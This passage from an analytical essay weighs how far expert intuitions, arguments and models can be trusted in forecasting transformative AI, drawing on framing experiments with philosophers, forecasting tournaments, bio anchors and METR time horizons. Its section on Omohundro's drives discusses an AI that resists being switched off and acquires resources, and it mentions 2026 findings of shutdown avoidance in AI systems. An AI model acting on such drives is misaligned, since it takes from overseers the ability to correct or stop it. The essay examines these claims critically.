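Participants also chose between two programmes for dealing with a disease that would otherwise kill 800 people. One would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everybody and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Some participants read how many people would "be saved" and others read how many would "die", but the outcomes described were equivalent. A similar question about a nuclear accident gave similar results, so the figures below combine the two.

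| Who gave the answer | Switch first | Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| *Same rating for both boxcar cases* | | |
| Everyone who read Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| Everyone who read Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |
| Professors specialising in ethics | 26% | 56% |
| All other philosophers | 42% | 52% |

| Who chose the risky programme | "Die" wording | "Saved" wording |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 79% | 32% |
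| Other academics | 83% | 43% |

The philosophers were no less susceptible to order or wording than the other academics, and the experiment was large enough that even a small advantage would probably have shown up. Ethics specialists shifted more than their colleagues, but that comparison included only 99 of them, and the difference could be due to chance. Philosophers who said they had expertise on these problems, or a stable opinion about them, did no better. Half of all participants were told to think about other versions of each case and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the rest, but order and wording affected them just as much.

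We can tell that something has gone wrong here without knowing the right answer. The ethics professors were randomly assigned which case to read first, so the two groups should have been much alike. If 26% of one group and 56% of the other rated the acts the same, then at least roughly 30% of these professors would have given a different verdict had they read the cases in the other order. Their two verdicts can't both be right, because the acts are either equally bad or they aren't. Some professors may have thought one act was only slightly worse and given both the same number because the scale was coarse, but this should be equally common in both orders.

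The disease question is less clear. Both programmes save 200 people on average, so a philosopher who considers them equally good still has to pick one, and the wording could decide her choice without leading her into an error. But a gap of 47 percentage points would require a great many indifferent philosophers. People may also have understood "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the safe programme look better under that wording. But then the wording should have had the same effect on the second problem people read. In an earlier draft, *Professional Philosophers' Susceptibility to Order Effects and Framing Effects*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman report that on the second problem 60% of all participants chose the risky programme under the "die" wording and 56% under the "saved" wording. The gap had nearly vanished, apparently because people's first answers influenced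 their second.

In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), Horvath and Wiegmann described a large experiment on a wider range of biases. They randomly assigned moral philosophers and lay people to one of two versions of five scenarios. In one scenario, a man on a pier can make a noise that will draw a shark away from five swimmers and towards a fisherman, who will die. Participants said how far they agreed that he should make the noise, "which will result in" the five being saved in one version and the fisherman being killed in the other.

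Across all five scenarios, the wording affected both philosophers and lay people. It affected lay people somewhat more, but the difference was not statistically significant. When Horvath and Wiegmann analysed each scenario separately, they found a significant effect on philosophers only in a version of the disease problem, while lay people were also affected in the shark case. They call this a genuine advantage for the philosophers, but the evidence for it is weak, because a significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in the other don't show that the groups differ. One of the researchers also acknowledged, in reply to a comment, that the shark result for lay people would not be significant after correcting for having tested five scenarios.

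### Do the experiments test the right thing?

Rini, whose paper appeared before the larger boxcar experiment, objects that philosophers already know the trolley cases and other people don't. The two groups are therefore doing different mental tasks, so we can't tell directly from their answers whether they differ in skill. Schwitzgebel and Cushman chose familiar cases because they expected familiarity to help. A philosopher who reads Switch can guess that something like Push is coming and take it into account before answering. Any advantage this gave philosophers didn't make their answers more stable. The shark case avoids most of the problem because it was presumably new to both groups, and philosophers may have done a little better on it.

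Her more important point is that philosophers could be experts in either of two ways. They might have better intuitions, which irrelevant factors distort less, or they might make better use of ordinary intuitions by discarding the doubtful ones and checking the rest against each other. She traces the second idea to John Rawls, who wanted moral theory to start from "considered judgments", which people hold with confidence and continue to hold over time. If the experiments measure only fleeting reactions, they provide little evidence about the judgments that philosophers build theories on.

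Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to answer this objection by looking separately at philosophers who said their opinions were already stable. That is a reasonable test of whether philosophers can recognise their own considered judgments, and the result is not encouraging. But it doesn't capture how philosophers use intuitions in their work, because a philosopher who defends a principle in a book may have spent years on it and had to answer critics who encountered the cases in a different order or don't share the intuition at all.

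The evidence about general principles comes closer to testing this, but it is mixed. The doctrine of double effect holds that killing one person as a means of saving others is worse than killing one as a side effect. In the 2012 experiment, 62% of philosophers endorsed it after seeing the cases in one order and 46% after seeing them in the other. In the 2015 experiment the figures were 59% and 62%, so the effect did not reappear. Only 66 philosophers in the later experiment took part under conditions close to the original ones, too few to show whether the first result was a fluke. On another principle, 32% of philosophers who had read Drop said it was morally *better* to harm someone face to face than impersonally, against 22% of those who had read Push. So an example can influence a philosopher's principles, at least for a few minutes.

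Egler and Ross (2018), in *Philosophical expertise under the microscope*, agree that expertise is more likely to lie in what philosophers do with intuitions than in the intuitions themselves. But they reject the assumption that philosophers have one general skill that either protects them from bias or doesn't. Intuitions come from different mental processes, which go wrong in different ways. When people judge whether somebody knows something, they seem to use their everyday ability to read other minds, and they tend to forget that the other person lacks information they have. Verdicts on trolley cases seem to depend much more on an emotional reaction to causing harm. Training might help with one of these and not the other, so Egler and Ross want researchers to test whether particular skills protect against particular biases.

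Horvath and Wiegmann reach a similar position but think it does little to help defenders of expertise. Philosophers can't tell by reflection alone which biases they have escaped, and would need an experiment on each one to find out. Like Shanteau's auditors, they may be good at one part of the job and poor at another without noticing.

### Mizrahi's answer to Williamson

Mizrahi thinks the experiments make the dispute over the burden of proof pointless. His first argument is that irrelevant factors affect philosophers' intuitions just as they affect everyone else's, so philosophers' intuitions don't differ in the way the defence requires. For the boxcar and disease problems, this is a good answer to Williamson, who asked for specific evidence about trained people. But Mizrahi also relies on smaller experiments in which philosophers judged an act differently when they imagined doing it themselves.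 Horvath and Wiegmann tested for this effect with more statistical power and concluded that it probably doesn't exist in philosophers or in other people.

He then argues that a judgment tracks the truth reliably *only if* no irrelevant factor affects it, which would make everybody's intuitions unreliable. This standard is too strict. Bach describes experiments in which chess masters often abandoned the correct solution to a problem if they had just seen an unrelated one. Chess masters are still reliable at chess, and better at it than novices. An irrelevant influence shows that a judge makes some mistakes, but we need to know how many before we can decide whether to rely on that judge.

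Mizrahi's last argument is that intuition is like perception, and training can't change how things look. The sky looks blue even to a physicist who knows why it does. This may be true of colours, but dermatologists learn to see signs of disease in a rash that a medical student misses. *Forming Impressions*, a series of posts on expertise in perception and intuition, argues that reasoning can change intuitions too, and that much of philosophy consists of people persuading one another to adopt what they think are better ones. Weinberg and colleagues doubted that the new intuitions really are better.

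### What missing feedback can show by itself

Weinberg and colleagues concluded that if a profession gives people no way to learn from their mistakes, years spent in it are not much of a reason to trust their intuitions. That is about the strongest conclusion that missing feedback alone supports. It removes a reason for trust without adding a reason to think that any particular judgment is false.

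Clarke's conclusion that the judgments are probably inaccurate also requires evidence that people do badly at similar tasks when they lack feedback. Bach can reasonably argue that philosophical theorising is not similar enough to those tasks. AI forecasters can't make the same argument, because their task resembles long-term political forecasting, a standard example of a field where experts do poorly. Tetlock's specialists in nuclear proliferation are an exception, so the inference from lack of feedback to inaccuracy is still only probable.

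Only tests can show that experts do no better than novices, or that their answers contain mistakes. The experiments on philosophers revealed mistakes without an answer key. Researchers can do the same with judgments about AI, and to some extent they already have. AI researchers predicted that all occupations would be automated decades later than all tasks, and the wording of the question probably affected their answers much as "die" and "saved" affected the philosophers'. An experimenter could also ask half of a group of specialists for the chance that humanity survives the century and the other half for the chance that it doesn't, then check whether the answers add up to 100%. Any other total would be direct evidence of error, though the specialists could all be wrong even if the answers did add up.

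Most of this dispute concerns intuitions rather than arguments. According to Williamson, even Weinberg and colleagues accept that philosophical training improves people's informal argumentation and their close reading of texts. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite research in which philosophers did better than other people on short mathematical puzzles with tempting wrong answers, and philosophy graduate students were substantially better than comparison groups at evaluating arguments and evidence. Some philosophers nevertheless judged a case about a boxcar differently depending on which case they had read first.

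## Can an argument about AI justify belief without a track record?

Someone who judges a boxcar case unreliably may still be able to tell a good argument from a bad one. Defenders of judgments about transformative AI rely on this when they ask listeners to check their arguments instead of their track records.

### When the speaker stops mattering

In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagines Barry, a famous geologist, and Charles, a fourteen-year-old delinquent, each making a surprising claim about rocks. If neither gives a reason, a listener might sensibly judge Barry's claim 90% likely to be true and Charles's 10%. But if both then give full technical arguments that are equally good, and their references check out, Barry has at best a minor advantage.

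Yudkowsky explains this with a garden sprinkler. It runs for a tenth of the night, and while it runs, the chance that the pavement is slippery is 90%. Somebody who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%. Somebody who knows that the sprinkler is running should say 90%, and learning that it is also night changes nothing, because night matters only by making it more likely that the sprinkler is on. In the same way, an expert's belief is evidence because good arguments tend to convince experts. A listener who has the whole argument already has whatever convinced the expert:

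P(true | argument, expert believes it) = P(true | argument)

If this held exactly for arguments about AI, step 4 of the objection would fail for every reasoned judgment. This would not rebut step 4 for a figure given without reasoning, such as Hubinger's 10%.

The equation holds only if the listener can follow the argument and the speaker has left nothing out. Yudkowsky concedes that in practice nobody can stop relying on authority completely. A good authority is more likely to know about counterevidence that the argument omits, and judging how strong a step is may take intuitions from thirty years of experience. One commenter on his essay objected that full technical cases are rare and people often present only a small fraction of what convinced them. Another, writing 17 years later, had listened to many popular cranks and thought most experts would lose a debate with them, because audiences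 wrongly believe they can follow the technical points.

Stuart Armstrong considers expert opinion nearly worthless for predicting when AI will arrive, but he finds conclusions about how AI systems would behave much more solid, because they depend more on arguments than on expertise. He compares this to the iPhone. People kept failing to predict when such a device would arrive, but the ordinary economics of copying and competition still applied to it. The comparison is helpful, but companies had copied one another's successful products many times before the iPhone, so the economic premise had already passed many tests. An argument about how AI systems would behave needs premises with similar support, unless it can rely on logic alone.

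### Dreyfus against the experts

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, looked at how some well-known arguments about AI had turned out. One came from four researchers who proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1955. They thought ten people working for two months could make a significant advance on machines that use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. One of the four was Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, and another had designed one of IBM's first computers. They had direct feedback on what computers could and couldn't do. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the researchers' estimate would have seemed the most reliable one available at the time, but it was badly wrong.

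In 1965 Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no apparent background in AI, wrote a paper called "Alchemy and AI" for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. He pointed out that AI research kept repeating a cycle of early success, grand claims, unexpected difficulty and disappointment. He also argued that computers would struggle with ambiguous language, which people understand from its context. A reader could partly check this without knowing anything about computers. For example, "The chicken is ready to eat" can mean that the chicken is cooked or that it is hungry, and nothing in the sentence shows which. Armstrong and colleagues find that Dreyfus was often right, and for the right reasons.

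But Dreyfus also wrote that "the boundary may be near" for computers and that intelligent machines would have to be non-digital. By 2014, digital computers could beat everyone at chess, translate most passages understandably, and win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, whose clues are full of ambiguity. In 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Dreyfus had good reasons to think that the methods of 1965 would stall. But his conclusion that digital computers were near their limit also assumed that nobody would find better methods, and he had much less support for that.

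Dreyfus's example shows that a person can have a good argument without a track record, but it would have been less help to somebody deciding whom to believe in 1965. Armstrong and colleagues think a reader then would have been justified in finding Dreyfus's claims implausible, since he was contradicting people who knew far more about computers, and outsiders' predictions are usually wrong. Dreyfus is also well known partly because he was right, so to learn how reliable such arguments are, we would need to know how many other philosophers argued as confidently about computers and were wrong.

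### Omohundro's chess computer

In 2008, Steve Omohundro argued that almost any AI system with a goal would develop certain "drives", even if nobody had programmed them. One of his examples is a superintelligent computer whose only goal is to play chess well. It can't win any more games if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent people from doing so. It also has a reason to acquire more hardware, which could let it look further ahead in each game. The same reasoning applies to a machine whose goal is to prove theorems or sell shoes.

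Armstrong and colleagues distinguish the weak claim that such a system *could* develop these drives from the strong claim that it very likely *would*. They consider the weak claim nearly certain, because each step makes the machine better at achieving its original goal. The strong claim needs several premises that Omohundro did not establish.

One of these premises concerns rationality. Omohundro expected AI systems to turn their goals into a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number, and then to choose whatever makes the expected number highest. He relied on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which implies that others can exploit an agent whose choices don't fit this pattern. Suppose a machine prefers coffee to juice, tea to coffee, and juice to tea, and will pay a dollar to swap a drink for one it prefers. If it starts with juice, a trader can sell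 it coffee, then tea, then juice again, leaving it with the drink it started with and three dollars less.

People aren't perfectly consistent either, but they seldom lose money this way repeatedly. A machine that could protect itself as well as people do would be under little pressure to change. It might also decide that becoming a single-minded maximiser was dangerous, because it could permanently lose something it valued but had failed to include in its utility function. Armstrong and his co-authors think the pressure would be stronger if competitors were ready to exploit every weakness.

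Humans are also a possible counterexample. If almost any goal gives an intelligent agent a reason to seek power, most people should be seeking it, but many turn down high-powered careers. For Omohundro's strong claim to hold, either superintelligent AI systems must have different motives from these people, or these people would have to start seeking power if they became superintelligent. Either could be true, but Armstrong and colleagues found no real evidence for either in his paper.

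The strength of the drives also matters. A system might use an idle computer when it has permission but never break a rule to get one. It would be dangerous only if it wanted resources enough to harm people for them. Armstrong and colleagues think this is more likely if the system's goals are simple, because simple goals leave out most of what people care about.

When Omohundro wrote his paper, researchers had no systems on which to test it properly. By 2026, they had found tendencies to seek power and avoid shutdown in AI systems. These findings and that summer's hacking attack support the weak claim. They also count in Omohundro's favour, because he described the behaviour long before anyone could observe it.

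These examples give much less support to the strong claim. Researchers go looking for this kind of behaviour, so the examples they find don't show how common it is across all AI systems. The examples also don't establish what causes it. According to Omohundro, a system would avoid shutdown because it had worked out that it couldn't otherwise achieve its goal. But a system that learned from human writing might be imitating people, or the machines in science fiction. Researchers could test this by giving systems tasks that shutdown would not interfere with. If Omohundro's explanation is right, the resistance should mostly disappear, whereas a system that is only imitating might resist anyway. Even if he is right about the cause, we wouldn't know what a much more capable system would do once nobody could stop it.

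### Is checking an argument a skill?

People can find the mistake in a short puzzle about a bat and a ball without special practice. Longer arguments are harder to check, even for professionals whose work is mostly calculation. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) collects examples as part of a study of how often risk assessments go wrong. When hospital staff gave a drug, the dose was wrong about 1 to 2% of the time. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, roughly 11% of the statistical results contained errors. A mistake in a standard search procedure in the programming language Java went unnoticed for nine years because it mattered only when searching very large lists. Many of these people could find out when they had made a mistake, and their fields had clear rules about what counts as a mistake.

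Arguments about AI are mostly informal, and readers can easily miss an objection that nobody has raised yet. In the early 2000s, some writers argued that AI would have a "fast take-off", going from roughly human ability to vastly greater ability in a very short time. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* holds that it was unreasonable to be very confident of this at the time, because the arguments had significant gaps. When other writers later published arguments for a slower take-off, a number of people became much more sympathetic to that view. A careful reader in 2003 could have checked every premise of the original arguments without thinking of those objections.

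Criticism of this kind is a form of feedback, and people whose published arguments are criticized may get better at finding mistakes. The evidence that philosophy students are good at evaluating arguments suggests that people can learn this. But criticism doesn't teach them how often an argument with no visible mistakes has a true conclusion. To learn that, they would need to see many such arguments about new technologies and find out which conclusions came true. Otherwise, even someone excellent at finding mistakes may not know whether the conclusion of an argument that seems sound has a 30% or a 90% chance of being true.

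Careful reading can also show that an argument proves less than it seemed to. The computer scientist Bruce Edmonds showed that no intelligence can outperform every other in all possible circumstances. This would rule out superhuman AI only if such an AI had to outperform people in all possible circumstances. A machine could still outperform every person in any situation that a person will ever face. Armstrong and colleagues recommend stating hidden assumptions like this one, because opponents can then argue about one narrow point and readers can see which kind of expertise is relevant to it.

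Someone still has to judge a premise after it has been stated explicitly. We may agree that Omohundro's strong claim depends on whether AI systems will have simple goals, even though nobody knows how simple those goals will be. If people answer that question from intuition, they are again making unexplained judgments, though about a smaller question.

### Who looks for the counterarguments?

Nuño Sempere doubts both the long arguments for AI catastrophe and the way people come to believe them. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, he points out that early writers on AI risk often imagined an idealised reasoning machine, quite unlike systems that learn from large amounts of data. He thinks some of their concerns still apply, but isn't sure which ones.

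He is also wary of long chains of reasoning built from vague concepts. His example is the proposal that governments raise all their revenue from a tax on land value. Many people are persuaded that this tax wouldn't discourage anyone from producing land, since nobody can make more of it, or lead to any other wasteful decision. But "land value" is less clear than it seems, because somebody has to measure what the land would be worth without the buildings on it, and that measurement could lead to waste. Words such as "goal", "power" and "intelligence" could cause similar problems in an argument about AI.

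Sempere is also concerned about arguments based on what happens in the limit. He accepts that an arbitrarily powerful AI system would be very dangerous, and that AI may eventually become far more capable than people. But he argues that it doesn't follow that the first systems to exceed human ability will be that dangerous. Milder forms of the danger might appear earlier, which would give people time to respond.

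Sempere's most general objection is that the available arguments are a skewed selection. A small group of intelligent people has spent years developing arguments that AI is dangerous, but he knows of no group that has put as much effort into arguments against. People who find the idea absurd mostly work on other things. One of his fellow forecasters compares this with Christian apologetics, since Christianity has many more full-time defenders than full-time opponents. A newcomer who reads both sides may find the defenders' arguments better only because the defenders have had more time to prepare them.

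Critics have repeatedly proposed easy ways to make AI safe, sometimes from the audience at conferences, and each time those warning about the danger could point out a flaw. Armstrong and colleagues count this as evidence for the warnings, though not as proof. Selection would produce the same pattern. Someone who has spent ten years on a subject will usually win an argument, right or wrong, against someone who has thought about it for ten minutes.

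Because of this selection, AI-risk researchers' success in debates should convince us less than it otherwise would, but their conclusion may still be true. Sempere mentions that defenders of evolution also built up a large collection of answers to creationists, and they were right. The imbalance has probably shrunk as critics such as Narayanan and Kapoor have set out detailed cases of their own. Sempere remains fairly worried. He puts the chance of doom at about 10% and objects mainly to people who say 80% or more.

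### Eight weeks of argument

In a Forecasting Research Institute tournament, Karger and colleagues found that neither people worried about AI nor sceptics had materially changed the other side's views. Some readers suspected that the two sides had not engaged enough. In April and May 2023, the institute ran a follow-up in which both sides studied the same arguments for a long time. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to state each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds.

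For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues chose 11 people for each side. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists who had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100 and had explained their forecasts well. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew about AI, whom the organisers expected to give more than 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of them.

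The organisers asked the sceptics to read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky and other material on AI risk, and AI-risk experts answered their questions in three one-hour sessions. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with somebody from the other side and tried to summarise that person's position. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants forecast the chance of an "existential catastrophe", defined as either extinction or a collapse that kept the human population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

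| Chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

After eight weeks, the most worried sceptic still gave a lower forecast than the least worried member of the other group. Some of the small movement came from events rather than argument. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4.

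Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since both groups could summarise each other's arguments well. Disagreement about the next few years explains little of it. The participants and organisers suggested about 250 questions whose answers might change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would, in expectation, narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

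The median participant on each side also gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world. The median concerned participant said 2045, and the median sceptic said 2450. The groups' estimates of the chance that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

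Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining disagreement to general views about the world. The sceptics assumed that it usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as when humans spread across the continents and many large mammals died out. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics wanted evidence of AI systems doing dangerous things in the real world, which they said would change their forecasts. They made those forecasts before the findings of 2025 and 2026, so the study can't show how much such evidence would have changed them.

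According to Yudkowsky's equation, two people who fully understand the same argument should have little reason to disagree about what it proves. These two groups came fairly close to that understanding, but their medians were still far apart. Unless one group failed to share important information, at least one of them must have badly misjudged how much the arguments prove, and we can't tell which from the study. The study was also small, and the organisers chose participants because they disagreed strongly. People without a settled view might have changed their views more.

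### Allowing for a flawed argument

A reader who thinks an argument may be unsound doesn't have to accept or reject it outright. Ord and colleagues worked out how to allow for this in calculations of very small risks, such as the risk that a particle accelerator destroys the Earth. When physicists calculate such a risk, they give its probability on the assumption that their argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

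P(X) = P(X | A)P(A) + P(X | not A)P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is seriously flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. Multiplying these gives one in a million, so the reader's overall estimate is about a thousand times the report's, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

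Now suppose somebody has an argument that, if sound, makes it 90% likely that a certain kind of AI system would seek power at people's expense. A reader gives the argument even odds of being sound and would put the chance at 5% if it isn't. The reader should then believe

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.475, or 47.5%.

Allowing for the chance that an argument is unsound lowers very high estimates and raises very low ones, and it can change the low ones much more in proportion. Suppose a sceptic's argument gives a 0.12% chance of catastrophe, but there is a 10% chance that it is unsound, in which case the concerned group's 20% is right. The estimate rises to about 2.1%, more than 17 times the original. If an argument for 20% has the same 10% chance of being unsound, with 0.12% as the alternative, the estimate falls only to about 18%. This adjustment would count forecasters' doubt twice if they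 had already allowed for being wrong when they chose their numbers.

Critics can reply that the last two inputs are themselves guesses. Nobody has a count of how often arguments like Omohundro's turn out to be sound, and a reader who knows only that an argument has failed has little to go on in choosing a new probability. Ord and colleagues admit that accurate values are very unlikely to be available, but say that even crude ones can change how we see a risk. That is convincing for the report's one in a billion, because almost any reasonable guess about mistakes would raise it a great deal. For the AI argument, the result depends heavily on which guess the reader makes:

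| Chance the argument is sound | 1% if unsound | 5% if unsound | 20% if unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19% | 22% | 34% |
| 50% | 46% | 48% | 55% |
| 80% | 72% | 73% | 76% |

Most of the variation comes from the chance that the argument is sound, which someone with no practice judging arguments would struggle to estimate. A second argument for the same conclusion would help if it could fail only for unrelated reasons. If each argument had a 50% chance of being sound, both would fail only a quarter of the time. But arguments about AI often come from the same small group of people and rely on the same concepts, so one mistake could undermine several of them.

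*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the use of such rough inputs. It points out that the engineers who worried about the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to draw on either, and that people who can't avoid a choice often have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities. This is a good reason to make an estimate, but it doesn't make the estimate more accurate.

Another option is to leave out one of the guesses. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* imagines a die with a star on one side, no star on two others, and three sides that nobody has seen. The chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. The lower figure is called belief and the upper one plausibility. CSET prefers this approach for AI because the uncertainty comes mostly from ignorance rather than chance. In the 47.5% example, a reader who makes no guess about what happens if the argument fails can still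 put the probability between 45% (0.9 × 0.5) and 95% (45% + 50%). Even that wide range depends on the guess that the argument has a 50% chance of being sound.

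## Can a model of how AI develops take the place of practice?

A mechanistic model calculates a forecast from things people can measure, such as the price of computer chips and the length of the tasks that AI systems complete. People have no such measurement of the chance that an argument about AI is sound. If the model has the causes right, the forecaster doesn't need to have seen transformative AI arrive before. Scientists have forecast unprecedented events well in this way, though in the best examples they already understood the physics.

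### Asteroids and the atmosphere

The exception that Narayanan and Kapoor allow in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* is asteroid risk, which astronomers can extrapolate from small impacts. Suppose, in round figures, that a one-megaton impact happens once a century and that impacts with ten times the energy are eight times rarer. An impact of 100,000 megatons is five such steps up, so it should happen about once every

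100 × 8⁵ ≈ 3.3 million years.

If the true factor is seven instead of eight, the answer is 1.7 million years, which is still close enough for most purposes. The estimate is trustworthy because large impacts are the same kind of event as small ones, astronomers have data on thousands of small ones, and forecasts don't affect an asteroid's course.

The builders of the atomic bomb worried that the heat of an explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, which would heat the air around them and set off more fusion until the whole atmosphere burned. They had no smaller cases from which to estimate the risk. The reaction could spread only if fusion released energy faster than the hot air radiated it away. In a Los Alamos report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946), Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared the two rates at different temperatures, using pessimistic assumptions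 about how readily nitrogen fuses. They found that radiation always removed energy faster than fusion released it.

They only had to show that one quantity was bigger than another, not estimate a date or a probability, so a mistake would matter only if it was larger than the gap between the two quantities. Any physicist could repeat the calculation. Even so, they wanted further work because the argument was complicated and its experimental basis was unsatisfactory.

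A model can leave something out even when the physics is well understood. In 1954, weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15. Their model had left out the contribution of one form of lithium in the bomb, which they had assumed would be almost nothing.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a model that forecast when transformative AI would arrive, based on the amount of computation needed to train it. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky explains the model as a way to estimate how much it would cost to train an AI system as big as a human brain on the hardest tasks people do, and when somebody could afford it. An AI system learns by trial and error over a huge number of attempts, and this gets more expensive as the system gets larger and each attempt takes longer.

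The model has four main inputs: how much computation such training would take with the methods of 2020, how quickly better algorithms reduce that amount, how quickly computation gets cheaper, and how much a company will spend. Nobody knew the first number, so Cotra averaged several guesses from biology, giving more weight to the more plausible ones. The guesses that mattered most assumed a system about ten times the size of a human brain, in case digital brains are less efficient. They differed in how long each attempt at a task would take. Another guess was the computation that all animals' brains had done in the history of evolution.

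When Karnofsky wrote in 2021, training of this kind would have cost roughly a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. Cotra projected when AI companies would be able to afford it as the cost fell and their budgets grew, perhaps to $1 trillion or more. She estimated the chance of transformative AI at over 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. Karnofsky considered this the best method available, but he trusted it less than models of epidemics, which are simpler, or of the climate, which many experts have worked on for decades.

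People can now check some of the inputs. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a post-mortem from February 2026, compares them with figures from the research group Epoch AI. Cotra was close on spending and on the price of computation. But she expected "effective" computation, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, to grow 3.6 times a year, and it grew 10.7 times. If growth is constant, the wait is

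years = log(gap) / log(yearly growth).

The post-mortem puts the gap at about twelve orders of magnitude. Closing it takes 12/log₁₀ 3.6 ≈ 21.6 years at Cotra's rate and 12/log₁₀ 10.7 ≈ 11.7 years at the actual rate, which moves the date from about 2042 to 2032. The dates from fuller versions of the model moved by a similar amount. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research and got a median of 2043. When John Crox put the newer growth figures into Davidson's version in 2025, he got 2030.

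Most of the error came from Cotra's estimate of how fast algorithms improve. She relied mainly on a study of image-recognition systems from 2012 to 2019, in which the computation required for a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months, an improvement of 2^(12/16) ≈ 1.7 times a year. She lowered this to about 1.3, partly because researchers can improve more easily on a narrow task with a clear score than on a transformative one. The figure for leading AI systems turned out to be about 3, so 1.7 was already too low and her adjustment made the error larger. She had warned readers that she had spent less time on this input than on any of the others.

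Critics noticed some of this early. The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that such an elaborate model could depend on one or two numbers, and mentioned the figure for algorithms almost in passing. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought the model was overconfident because it used single fixed values for quantities that were uncertain and could change. Cotra let readers try other settings, but she still gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect.

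More worryingly, a reader of the post-mortem suggested that if Cotra had begun with the right figure for algorithms, she might have adjusted another input until the answer looked reasonable. We can't tell whether she would have, but any modeller who sees the answer while choosing the inputs could do this without noticing.

Different people can also get very different answers from the same model. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute ran Cotra's model using superforecasters' 2022 forecasts for some of the inputs, but kept her estimate of the computation needed.

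| Chance that somebody can afford the computation | Cotra's inputs | Superforecasters' inputs |
|---|---|---|
| by 2030 | about 8% | about 3% |
| by 2050 | about 46% | about 20% |
| by 2100 | about 78% | about 61% |

With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gave about 35% for 2070. But when the institute asked superforecasters directly for the chance of transformative AI by 2070, defined as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%, their median was 3.8%. The two questions differ, because a company could afford the computation without causing anything like that growth. Still, anyone who uses the model has to judge how far to trust the 35% without help from the calculation.

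In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised her probability of transformative AI to 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She did so partly because AI had progressed surprisingly fast, but she had also lowered the bar for what counts as transformative and come to think that training on short tasks might be enough. Those last two changes affect the part of the model that nobody has been able to check. According to Astral Codex Ten, the biological guesses fit how far AI still seems to have to go, and Crox's 2030 fits what people now expect. But agreement with current opinion doesn't test the model, and we will learn how much computation is enough only once a system succeeds.

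### Extrapolating METR's time horizons

Many forecasters now start from what AI systems can do instead of from the size of a brain. A system's 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks is how long experts take to do tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing.

METR put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. To reach a working month of 167 hours, the horizon has to double

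log₂(167/12) ≈ 3.8 times.

If it doubles every four months, this takes about 15 months, until May 2027. If it doubles every seven months, METR's estimate for 2019 to 2025, it takes about 27 months, until May 2028. Recent estimates are close to four months. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo puts the current doubling time at four months and his colleague Eli Lifland at 4.5.

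METR has since reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for the Mythos preview. We would expect this if fast growth had continued, but a minimum can't show how fast the growth was. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The extrapolation to a month therefore begins at about the point where METR can no longer check it. Building longer tasks and paying experts to complete them is also much more expensive, and Kokotajlo worried in late 2025 that METR might have more or less given up measuring horizons by 2027.

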